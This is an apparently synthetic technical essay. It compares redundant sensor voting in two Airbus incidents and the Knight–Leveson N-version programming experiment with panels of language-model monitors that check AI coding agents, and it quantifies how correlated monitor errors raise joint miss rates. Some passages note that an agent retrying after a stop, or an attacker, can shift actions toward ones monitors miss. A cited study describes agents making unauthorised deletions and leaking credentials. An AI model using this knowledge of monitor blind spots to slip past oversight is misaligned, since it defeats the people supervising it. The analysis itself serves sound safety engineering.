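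$$\left|x-\frac{2x+y}{3}\right| = \frac{|x-y|}{3}, \qquad \left|y-\frac{2x+y}{3}\right| = \frac{2|x-y|}{3}$$

Sensor 3 is always twice as far from the mean as the other two, so it crosses the threshold first, whichever reading is right. If the true angle is 1.5° and two sensors have frozen at 4.5°, the mean is 3.5°. The wrong readings are 1° from the mean, and the correct one is 2° from it.

The computers compare the resulting angle with a limit called alpha prot. If the angle reaches that limit while a pilot is flying by hand, the high angle-of-attack protection activates. The sidestick then sets a target angle of attack instead of controlling the nose directly. Releasing the stick sets the target to alpha prot, and pulling it fully back sets it to a slightly higher limit, alpha max, which is still below the stall. For this protection, a demand is a real approach to a stall.

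### Perpignan: a protection that never activated

XL Airways Germany had leased the A320 registered D-AXLA from Air New Zealand and was about to return it after maintenance and repainting. Albright's case study of the flight reproduces the findings of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau. On 24 November 2008, three days before the accident, workers rinsed dust off the fuselage. They did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors, although the cleaning procedure required it. Water got into sensors 1 and 2 and stayed there. Electric current heats the vanes in flight, but nothing heats the inside of the sensor body, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French report.

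The flight on 27 November was to check the aeroplane's systems before the handover. While it cruised at 32,000 feet, the water froze and both vanes stuck within about two minutes, at 4.2° and 3.8°. These were normal angles for cruising, and the crew got no warning. The angles were close because both vanes had been following the same airflow until the ice stopped them. Sensor 3 would have read about the same at that moment, so comparing the three readings could not reveal the fault.

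The readings must have diverged later, when the aeroplane slowed and its true angle of attack rose. The French findings, as Albright reproduces them, show that sensor 3 was working but not how the computers treated it. If the comparison worked as BFU describes, the computers kept using sensors 1 and 2 and would have rejected sensor 3 once its reading differed enough from theirs.

A different comparison, between two estimates of the aeroplane's weight, did reveal the problem. One set of computers estimated the weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. The two results disagreed, and a cockpit display showed a message to check the weight, which nobody noticed. This check could expose the frozen pair because the fuel calculation did not depend on the vanes.

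The checks included slowing down until the stall protection activated. Airbus's manual for such flights, written for test crews, specifies an altitude of 14,000 feet for this check. The XL Airways pilots had not been trained for it. Air traffic control had already refused some of their manoeuvres, and they were fitting in the remaining checks where they could. They levelled off at 3,000 feet and let the speed fall.

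The aeroplane slowed to 107 knots, the lowest speed that the protection should have allowed, but the protection did not activate. The speed display did not help either, because the computers calculated its limits from the frozen angles, in direct proportion to the current airspeed, so the limits fell as the aeroplane slowed. At 99 knots, when the aeroplane was already close to a stall, a separate stall warning sounded. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes this warning to sensor 3, the only sensor that was reading correctly.

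By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to its full nose-up position. A working protection would have prevented that. When the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose too strongly for him to hold it down, even with the stick fully forward. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning, with the aircraft just above the sea.

The BEA attributed the accident to the crew's loss of control during an improvised demonstration, when blocked sensors made it impossible for the protection to activate. It listed the low height of the demonstration and the rinsing of the aircraft with its sensors unprotected among the contributing factors. The frozen sensors might well have done no harm on an ordinary flight, since airline pilots rarely get near a stall. This crew deliberately flew slowly enough to need the protection and relied on it to intervene.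 They had minimum speeds at which to break off the demonstration but did not use them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the BEA stressed that a crew "must anticipate the incorrect functioning of the system under test".

### Bilbao: a protection that activated without need

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321, registered D-AIDP, took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 people on board. All three angle-of-attack sensors worked normally at take-off. Eight minutes later, at about 19,500 feet and −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze. The flight recorder shows constant values of 4.2° and 4.6°, and Airbus's analysis puts the recorded angle at 4.5°. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, so all three would presumably have passed a workshop test.

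The frozen readings did no harm at first. But alpha prot, the angle of attack above which the protection can activate, falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. Near 31,000 feet, at Mach 0.675, it had dropped to 4.2°, 0.3° below the angle the computers were using. The protection had not yet activated because, with the autopilot on, the angle must be 1° above alpha prot. The captain noticed the protection band on the speed display rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb, then switched off the autopilot to lower the nose a little, and the protection activated at once.

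The nose went from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aeroplane was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle until it is back at the limit, but here the sensors were frozen and the measured angle could not change. The dive also increased the speed, which lowered the limit further and widened the gap between the measured angle and the limit that the computers were lowering the nose to close.

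The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back. The captain then took over, pulled it all the way, and levelled off at about 27,000 feet. This worked because alpha max was 5.8° at the start of the dive, so a strong pull could still set a target above the frozen 4.5°. BFU's description implies that if the speed rises until alpha max is below the frozen reading, the aircraft will pitch down even with the stick fully back. *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), from the European aviation regulator EASA, warns of a nose-down movement that full back stick cannot stop.

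Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* attributes the loss of the correct reading to a rule that treats two similar values as right. That describes the rule fairly, but by BFU's timings, the computers did not reject unit 3 until 62 seconds after the protection activated. Even before then, sensor 3 had no influence on the dive, because the computers were already taking the angle from sensors 1 and 2 alone.

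The rejection did affect the diagnosis. The aeroplane's fault display listed angle-of-attack sensor 3 as faulty, although it was the only one that worked. The captain still had to pull the stick more than halfway back to stay level, and the crew asked the airline's technicians for help by text message. The technicians suggested looking up the angle readings and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off, which changed nothing, and then switched it back on. After reviewing the readings from all three sensors, the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen.

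The crew then switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they dropped into alternate law, a mode with fewer automatic protections, and the stall protection switched off. The autopilot worked again about 55 minutes after the dive began.

### What Airbus and the regulators changed

Airbus issued an emergency procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA made it mandatory the next day in Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2014-0266-E. Airlines had to add it to the flight manual and inform their crews before the next flight. Pilots who face the same false activation are to switch off two of the three air data units, which disables the protection by putting the aeroplane into alternate law.

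EASA next addressed the sensors, finding that certain models from UTC Aerospace (formerly Goodrich) and Sextant/Thomson seemed more susceptible to bad conditions than the newest Thales model. All three sensors on D-AIDP were UTC Aerospace units of the same type, and *Not just the 737* (Frankel, 2019) reports that those on D-AXLA came from the same manufacturer. The May 2015 directive required airlines to replace the affected UTC Aerospace sensors on the captain's and first officer's sides with the Thales model, within 7 months on the A318 and A321 and within 22 months on the A319 and A320. For one UTC Aerospace version, EASA soon cut these deadlines to 4 and 7 months, respectively.

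Airlines could keep a UTC Aerospace sensor in the standby position, so some aeroplanes may now fly with two makes of sensor. This makes it less likely that all three sensors freeze together. But it would not have changed the vote on either flight, because the vote still discards sensor 3's reading when two identical sensors freeze at the same angle. Using different makes for sensors 1 and 2 would probably have helped more.

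A US Department of Transportation rule also requires flight-control computers with better monitoring for blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) lets airlines remove the emergency procedure from the manual once an aeroplane has both the newer computers and an approved set of sensors.

### One kind of fault, two opposite errors

Both outcomes follow from one condition. Let $\alpha_0$ be the frozen reading and $\alpha_{\text{prot}}$ the limit at the current speed. With a pilot flying by hand, the protection activates when

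$$\alpha_0 \geq \alpha_{\text{prot}}$$

The comparison does not use the true angle of attack. D-AXLA was flying slowly, so the limit stayed above the frozen reading and the protection could not activate, however close the aeroplane came to a stall. On D-AIDP, which was flying fast, the limit fell below the frozen reading and the protection activated when there was no danger.

| | D-AXLA, 2008 | D-AIDP, 2014 |
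|---|---|---|
| Frozen readings | 4.2° and 3.8° (at the sensor) | 4.2° and 4.6° (corrected for the aeroplane) |
| Speed | Slowing to 99 knots | Mach 0.675, increasing |
| Limit | Above the frozen readings | 0.3° below the angle in use |
| Error | Miss | False activation |
| Height | About 3,000 feet | Nearly 31,000 feet |
| Result | Seven deaths | About 4,000 feet lost, no injuries |

Unlike the plant's stuck actuator, a frozen vane can cause either error, so it belongs in the beta factors for both.

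No choice of how many sensors must agree would have given the right result on both flights. If any one sensor could activate the protection (1oo3), sensor 3 would have activated it on D-AXLA, but the frozen pair would still have triggered it on D-AIDP and pushed the nose down. If all three had to agree (3oo3), sensor 3 would have prevented the dive on D-AIDP, but the frozen pair would still have blocked the protection on D-AXLA. If two had to agree (2oo3), the frozen pair would have outvoted sensor 3 on both flights.

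Siding with the majority is probably right most of the time, so the computers should not trust the sensor that disagrees instead. In the PDS figures for plant transmitters, $\beta$ is 15% and $\beta_2$ is 0.5. If $Q$ is the probability that a given device has failed, the probability that a given transmitter fails alone is $0.775Q$, and the probability that the other two fail together while it still works is $0.075Q$. If failed transmitters agree with each other, a transmitter that disagrees with the other two is the only correct one in $0.075/0.85$ of cases, or about 9%. The figure for aircraft sensors will be different, and the computers cannot tell from the three readings alone when the majority is wrong.

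Two broken vanes can get stuck at different angles, and their disagreement then reveals the fault. But two AI monitors that return only "allow" or "stop" always agree when both are wrong about an action, because only one wrong verdict is possible. Majority voting protects against a minority of wrong verdicts but doesn't reveal when the majority is wrong. Detecting that requires information the vote doesn't use, such as the fuel record on D-AXLA.

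### When stopping is not safe

A shutdown valve that closes by mistake usually interrupts production. An aeroplane in flight has no equivalent safe state to default to. Lowering the nose is the right response to an approaching stall, but it is dangerous close to the ground. Frankel notes that the Lufthansa fault could have ended in disaster soon after departure. D-AXLA was flying at 3,000 feet, less than the height that D-AIDP lost.

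For most of an agent's actions, the plant is the better comparison, because a blocked command leaves things as they were. That stops being true when the agent is halfway through a job. If it has shut down an old server and the monitor blocks the command that starts the replacement, the block prolongs the outage. The risk is probably greater with a monitor that acts on its own, for instance by undoing changes or revoking access, because a false alarm then causes an action nobody wanted. Someone has to be able to switch such a monitor off quickly, as Airbus pilots now can, even though that also makes it easier to bypass the monitor when it is right.

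## Twenty-seven programs for one task: why separate development did not give independent failures

The frozen vanes on each Airbus had the same design and were exposed to the same weather. Programs that different people write for the same task have no such physical link, and *N-version programming* relies on the expectation that they will fail independently. Several people or teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, all the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's output. Swedish State Railways used a two-version form around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. High costs kept the technique mostly within safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with many versions of a program.

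*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test whether separately developed programs fail independently.

### A million inputs

The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads radar echoes as points on a plane, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius), and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program had a different set of tests so that a common set would not remove the same faults from all of them.

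Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, and a single wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs correspond to about twenty years of use, because each input represents an unusual event on the radar.

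The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If $p_i$ is the failure rate of program $i$ and the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$$

The probability $P_1$ that exactly one fails follows in the same way, and $1-P_0-P_1$ is the probability that two or more fail together. With the observed failure rates, this formula gives about 127 such inputs in a million, but the actual number was 1,255. The difference is 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

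The gap is much wider for larger groups. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, whereas fewer than one such input would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Results varied widely between pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. So $c$, the chance that the second fails given that the first has, was 100% for this pair. Version 20 would have been useless as a backup to version 8, even though it failed on only 0.09% of inputs overall. But of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same input.

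### Different code, same mistakes

The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. That omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers.

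Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake, as they had corrected it after an earlier experiment. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Even the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

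The critics argued that a casual classroom process had produced poor programs and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the 0.07% failure rate compared well with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that UCLA's inputs may have been chosen to be difficult. More testing might not have helped much with shared faults. In a separate study of eight programs, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind simultaneous failures. A plausible reason is that a tester may overlook the same cases as the programmer.

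The critics also pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of identical faults was among the 82 removed before acceptance. But testing after acceptance found five more faults, and two of those were an identical pair. Counting identical faults also doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause programs to fail on the same inputs. Many simultaneous failures in the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code. The UCLA specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

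The best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA team that included one of them, John Kelly. The team collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply is convincing on independence. It settles less about how far the result extends, because these were short programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to the one application. They also never claimed that redundancy was useless. Groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that these are averages and that some groups of three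 were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

### Why hard inputs make programs fail together

The explanation predates the 1986 paper. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined the population of all programs that developers might write to a given specification. The *difficulty* of an input $x$, written $\theta(x)$, is the probability that a program picked at random from this population fails on it.

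Pick two programs separately and give both the same input. Once the input is fixed, one program's failure has no bearing on the other's, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But nobody knows in advance which input will come, so the useful figure is the average over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

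The first term is what independence predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (leaving aside inputs that never occur). So programs fail together more often than independence predicts even if their authors never met and had nothing in common. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, which makes it more likely that the other fails too. Dividing by $E[\theta]$ gives

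$$c = E[\theta] + \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

Suppose that each monitor has a 50% chance of missing each action in a particular 10% of dangerous actions, and never misses the rest. Each monitor then misses 5% of dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, two monitors would both miss 0.25%, but they actually both miss $0.1 \times 0.5^2$, or 2.5%, ten times as many. The variance in the chance of a miss across actions accounts for the other 2.25 percentage points, and $c$ is 50%.

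A 2oo3 vote does even worse here. On a hard action, each of the three monitors is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time. The group therefore misses 5% of dangerous actions, the same share as one monitor. If the monitors failed independently, it would miss only 0.7%. If each monitor missed 60% of the hard actions, 2oo3 would miss 65% of them and a majority of five would miss 68%. Eckhardt and Lee show that on any input that more than half the population gets wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Under 1oo2 with the same 60% miss rate, a second monitor would still stop 40% of the hard actions that the first one misses.

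The same algebra explains why two plant transmitters that technicians test on the same day have a combined PFD a third higher than the square of their average PFD. Time since the last test takes the place of difficulty, and its variance accounts for the extra third.

For false stops, difficulty is the chance that a randomly chosen monitor stops a given harmless action. The hard cases are harmless actions that look dangerous. The variance of difficulty across harmless actions can be quite different from the variance, for misses, across dangerous actions.

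The beta factor is a fixed share of failures, whereas Eckhardt and Lee derive the dependence between programs from how $\theta(x)$, the probability that a program fails on input $x$, varies across inputs. That variance is hard to obtain because, as Littlewood and colleagues note, estimating $\theta(x)$ for one input would take many independently developed programs. AI monitors are cheaper to run in large numbers than student programs were to write, so a rough estimate may be feasible. But a few companies train most of the underlying models, so it is less clear what population the monitors come from.

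### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every program comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose that a project manager makes two teams use different programming languages or testing regimes. An input that is hard for programs written by method A may then be easy for those written by method B. With a separate difficulty function for each method, the formula becomes

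$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Joint failure is rarer than it would be under independence if and only if the covariance is negative. For monitors, this means B misses a smaller share of the dangerous actions that A misses than of dangerous actions in general, so $c$ is below B's own miss rate.

If A misses half of one group that makes up 10% of dangerous actions, and B misses half of a different 10%, each misses 5% and they never miss the same action. But opposite strengths alone don't guarantee a joint miss rate as low as independence predicts. Suppose there are two kinds of hard action, each making up 5% of the total. Monitor A misses 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, and B does the reverse, so each still misses 5% overall. Together they miss 0.9%, far less than the 4.1% for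 two monitors of type A, but more than three times the 0.25% that independence predicts. This is because both monitors catch all of the other 90% of actions, so even B's 10% miss rate on the first kind is twice its overall average.

According to Littlewood and colleagues, the correlation between methods was positive in the data from the 27 programs. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted faults, which they call rather contrived. They see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Building monitors on models from different companies could plausibly lower the covariance, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

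Diversity can also increase misses. If method B is much worse than method A, a pair with one program from each method may miss more dangerous actions than a pair made by method A alone. Majority voting can miss more than any of its monitors would alone. Suppose that three kinds of dangerous action each make up 5% of all dangerous actions, and that each of three monitors misses a different two of these kinds but catches everything else. Each monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, but each of the three kinds gets past two monitors, so 2oo3 misses 15%.

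### Can software have a failure probability?

A program's faults are there from the start, whereas a transmitter wears out at an unpredictable moment. If a program fails on an input, it will fail on that input every time until someone fixes the fault, so giving software a PFD can seem meaningless.

IEC 61508 partly reflects this view. It divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, and counts all software failures as systematic. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines such a failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can eliminate. According to the standard, as quoted in a mailing-list message titled *Systematic and random error in systems*, nobody can accurately quantify systematic failures because the events leading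 to them are hard to predict.

Developers therefore follow prescribed techniques for specifying, writing and checking the software instead of calculating its failure rate. The demands are stricter at higher safety integrity levels. Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that the result is a "systematic capability", a grade for how suitable a component is for a safety function at a given level. Ladkin adds that probabilities were left out deliberately, a choice that remains controversial. Voting on the standard's third edition closed in November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The new edition clarifies how the standard's scope relates to AI but keeps the distinction between integrity level and systematic capability.

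The objection confuses the fault with the arrival of the input that triggers it. Ladkin's chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* accepts that a program always fails on certain inputs but points out that those inputs may arrive at random. Littlewood and colleagues make the same argument with a *demand profile*, a list of the probabilities $Q(x)$ with which each demand occurs. If $F$ is the set of demands on which the program fails, then

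$$\text{PFD} = \sum_{x \in F} Q(x)$$

The set $F$ is fixed, and all the randomness is in $Q$. The same approach also covers a language model that samples its output and may return different verdicts on the same action, with each demand weighted by how often the model gets it wrong.

This PFD differs from a transmitter's, which is the average share of time the device can't respond. According to Ladkin's chapter, software that runs and gives a wrong answer is still available, so by that measure its PFD could be zero even though it fails. The miss probability $m$ of an AI monitor is a PFD in the software sense, and it holds only for a stated mix of dangerous actions. If the share of hard actions in the example above rises from 10% to 40%, the same monitors miss more: one monitor misses 20% of dangerous actions instead of 5%, and both miss 10% instead of 2.5%.

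That is a concern for agents, because the monitor's verdicts can change the mix of actions it checks. If Claude Code's agent tries another way after a stop and the new attempt is also dangerous, it may well be harder for the monitor to recognise. An attacker who can choose the actions may shift the mix much further.

Tests must also present demands in the proportions expected in use. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a program must handle about 4,600 such demands in a row without a failure to give 99% confidence that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is no higher than 0.001. A program with a PFD of exactly 0.001 would manage that only 1% of the time. If two programs each pass this test, that does not establish a PFD of one in a million for the pair, because the calculation would again assume independence. Testing the pair directly to that level would take about 4.6 million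 demands without a joint failure. Life-critical software needs even lower failure rates, and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* concludes that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for such software.

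## Panels of language models: how far their errors coincide

The 27 programs failed together although their programmers had little in common beyond the task. Language models may well have more in common, such as overlapping training text, similar training methods and, on a panel of monitors, often the same instructions. But researchers can run them on thousands of test cases at low cost and measure how often they err together instead of guessing a beta factor.

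### Sixteen models score the same coding sessions

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 models as monitors of coding agents. The researchers took real coding sessions and had a language model insert a failure of one of five kinds: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, unauthorised deletions, ignored instructions, or other safety and security problems. This gave 2,904 transcripts. Each monitor was told which kind of failure to look for, read a whole transcript, and gave a severity score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic).

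These monitors grade finished sessions and don't block anything, but we can treat their scores as verdicts by setting a threshold, here a stop at 7 or more. In one transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline and changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 scored it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2, so all three Claude models would have missed it. In another transcript, the agent saved a website token that is public by design, and the reference severity was 2. The same Claude models scored it 2 or 3, but GPT-5.5 scored it 7, which would have been a false stop.

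To find out whether the models err together, the researchers correlated the differences between each model's scores and the reference scores across transcripts. The correlation was as high as 0.78 between pairs of Claude models and was 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. There was no comparable pattern within the Gemini family.

The correlation $\rho$ determines how much averaging can help. If $n$ models have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the error of their average score has variance

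$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With two models and a correlation of 0.78, the typical error falls by only 6%. With unrelated errors it would fall by 29%. (This leaves out any constant amount by which a model scores too high or too low, which a correlation doesn't register.)

Every best-scoring panel of two or three models in the study combined models from different families. Opus 4.8 was the best single model at ranking transcripts by severity, and its rank correlation with the reference was 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro to that pair raised it to 0.92. This small gain is probably overstated, because the researchers picked the best panels on the same transcripts they used to report the results. The three-model panel also costs $0.89 per transcript, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone. Mixing looks more attractive for cheap models,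 since the average of two often beat a single expensive model.

The reference scores are a bigger problem, because models produced them too. A pipeline of several models, given the failure inserted into each transcript, assigned each score. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases they checked by hand, but they acknowledge that it may still be biased. Any mistake in a reference score shifts every monitor's apparent error in the same direction, which tends to raise all the correlations. This effect could not easily explain why the Claude models resemble each other more than the Gemini models do.

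### Why asking the same model again helps so little

A cheaper kind of panel is one model asked several times. Write a model's score for a transcript as the true severity, plus a bias $b$, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The bias is how far off the model is on average when it scores that transcript many times. Averaging $k$ scores gives an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

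More calls reduce the second term but not the first. Apollo Research found that repeated calls barely improved most models' scores, and that the strongest models gained little because their scores hardly varied from call to call. Even for small models, making the second call to a different model was almost always better, because two models' biases can partly cancel. On the public token, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1 and Opus 4.8 scored 3, and their average, 2, is the reference score.

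Yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeatedly asked models which of two answers was better and took the majority vote. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Errors in the Qwen3 models' repeated answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost no information.

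*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 repeats on average to match, with 95% probability, the verdict that the same model gave over 50 trials. Repetition can therefore make a monitor more consistent, but it only brings the verdict closer to the model's usual one, which may be wrong on a hard action.

A designer could instead let any one of the repeated calls stop the action. If a model misses a certain action 60% of the time at random, three calls all miss it only 22% of the time. But a single mistaken flag then stops a harmless action, so false stops become more frequent. The rule also helps little when the model makes the same mistake on nearly every call.

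### Agreement on wrong answers

If the extra votes should come from other models, someone still has to choose which ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied what makes two models err alike. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They excluded the other questions because accurate models agree most of the time just by being right.

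The study used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Helm covers 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong choices. Random errors would coincide a third of the time, but the models' errors coincided 60% of the time. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten choices. Random errors there would coincide 12.7% of the time, but the models' errors coincided 42.3% of the time.

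A regression then related each pair's agreement to the properties of its models. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts that, when both are wrong, two Helm models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so 74% of the time. So more accurate models, which a designer would prefer as monitors, also tend to make more similar mistakes.

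This measure can't be used directly as $c$, the chance that a second monitor misses a danger that the first has missed, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't include how often that happens. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so models could choose the same one even if they were built differently.

The same study includes an experiment closer to monitoring, in which one model's answers were the key for marking other models. The marking model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own family, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A monitor from the same family as the agent may likewise approve an action that rests on a mistake the monitor would also have made.

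### From a correlation to a miss rate

Studies from 2026 measured how often models are wrong on the same item, which is closer to what a monitor designer needs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify 1,000 pairs of sentences (the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither), with the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Dividing $n$ by the bracket in the variance formula above gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

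$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The panel's effective number of independent votes can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6, however many models join, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the models' errors. The nine-model majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the first 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9.1% of the time. Disagreement among the human labellers explained only 7% of the shortfall from independent voting. Items can be hard for models for reasons that don't trouble people, so human disagreement is a poor measure of difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense.

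Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, even though each model came from a different company.

Such a correlation converts easily into $c$. If two monitors each err with probability $m$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both err with probability $m^2 + \rho m(1-m)$. Dividing by $m$ gives

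$$c = m + \rho(1-m)$$

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, $c$ is about 60%. The pair of plant transmitters had $c$ = 18%, which by the same formula means a correlation of 0.15. That is nearly equal to their beta factor and about a quarter of the correlation for the three leading models. Two of the hypothetical monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 6% under 1oo2, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

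That conversion is rough because preferring the worse of two responses is neither a miss nor a false stop, and the correlation may differ between misses and false stops, as beta factors can in a plant. Still, for strong models, 0.56 is a better starting guess than zero.

The studies seem to disagree about whether mixing developers helps. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as within one company (0.40). But the one company was Google, whose Gemini models are the family in which Apollo Research also found no strong resemblance. Kohli had only two same-developer pairs, which were slightly more alike than the average cross-developer pair, yet the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. The evidence suggests that it is worth avoiding two Claude models or two GPT models, but that using different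 developers does not guarantee different errors. Using a different kind of system may not guarantee them either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of judge, the decision model.

### Unequal members

Weaker models often make different mistakes from stronger ones. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models (which anyone can download). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. On a second, harder dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

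Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, explains why a weaker partner is risky. Let $r$ be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and $d$ the share that only the stronger one gets right. If the stronger model's accuracy is higher by $\Delta$, then

$$d = r + \Delta$$

Because the weaker model is wrong more often, its votes can overturn more right answers than wrong ones, and the imbalance grows with the gap in accuracy. Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models, with the weaker model's votes counting for 40% of the total. On a large set of science questions, 20 pairs beat their stronger member. On digital forensics tasks, where the gaps were large relative to $r$, only 7 did, and the average pair scored 3.5 points below its stronger member.

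Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 4,060 trios from 30 models and found that the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of them. The figure rises to 19% when the best member is chosen on half of the questions and compared with the majority vote on the other half. This comparison is fairer, since a designer doesn't know in advance which monitor will be best.

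The effect doesn't even require shared errors. Suppose that the best of three monitors misses 2% of dangerous actions and the other two each miss $m$, all independently. The 2oo3 vote misses

$$m^2 + 2(0.02)\,m(1-m)$$
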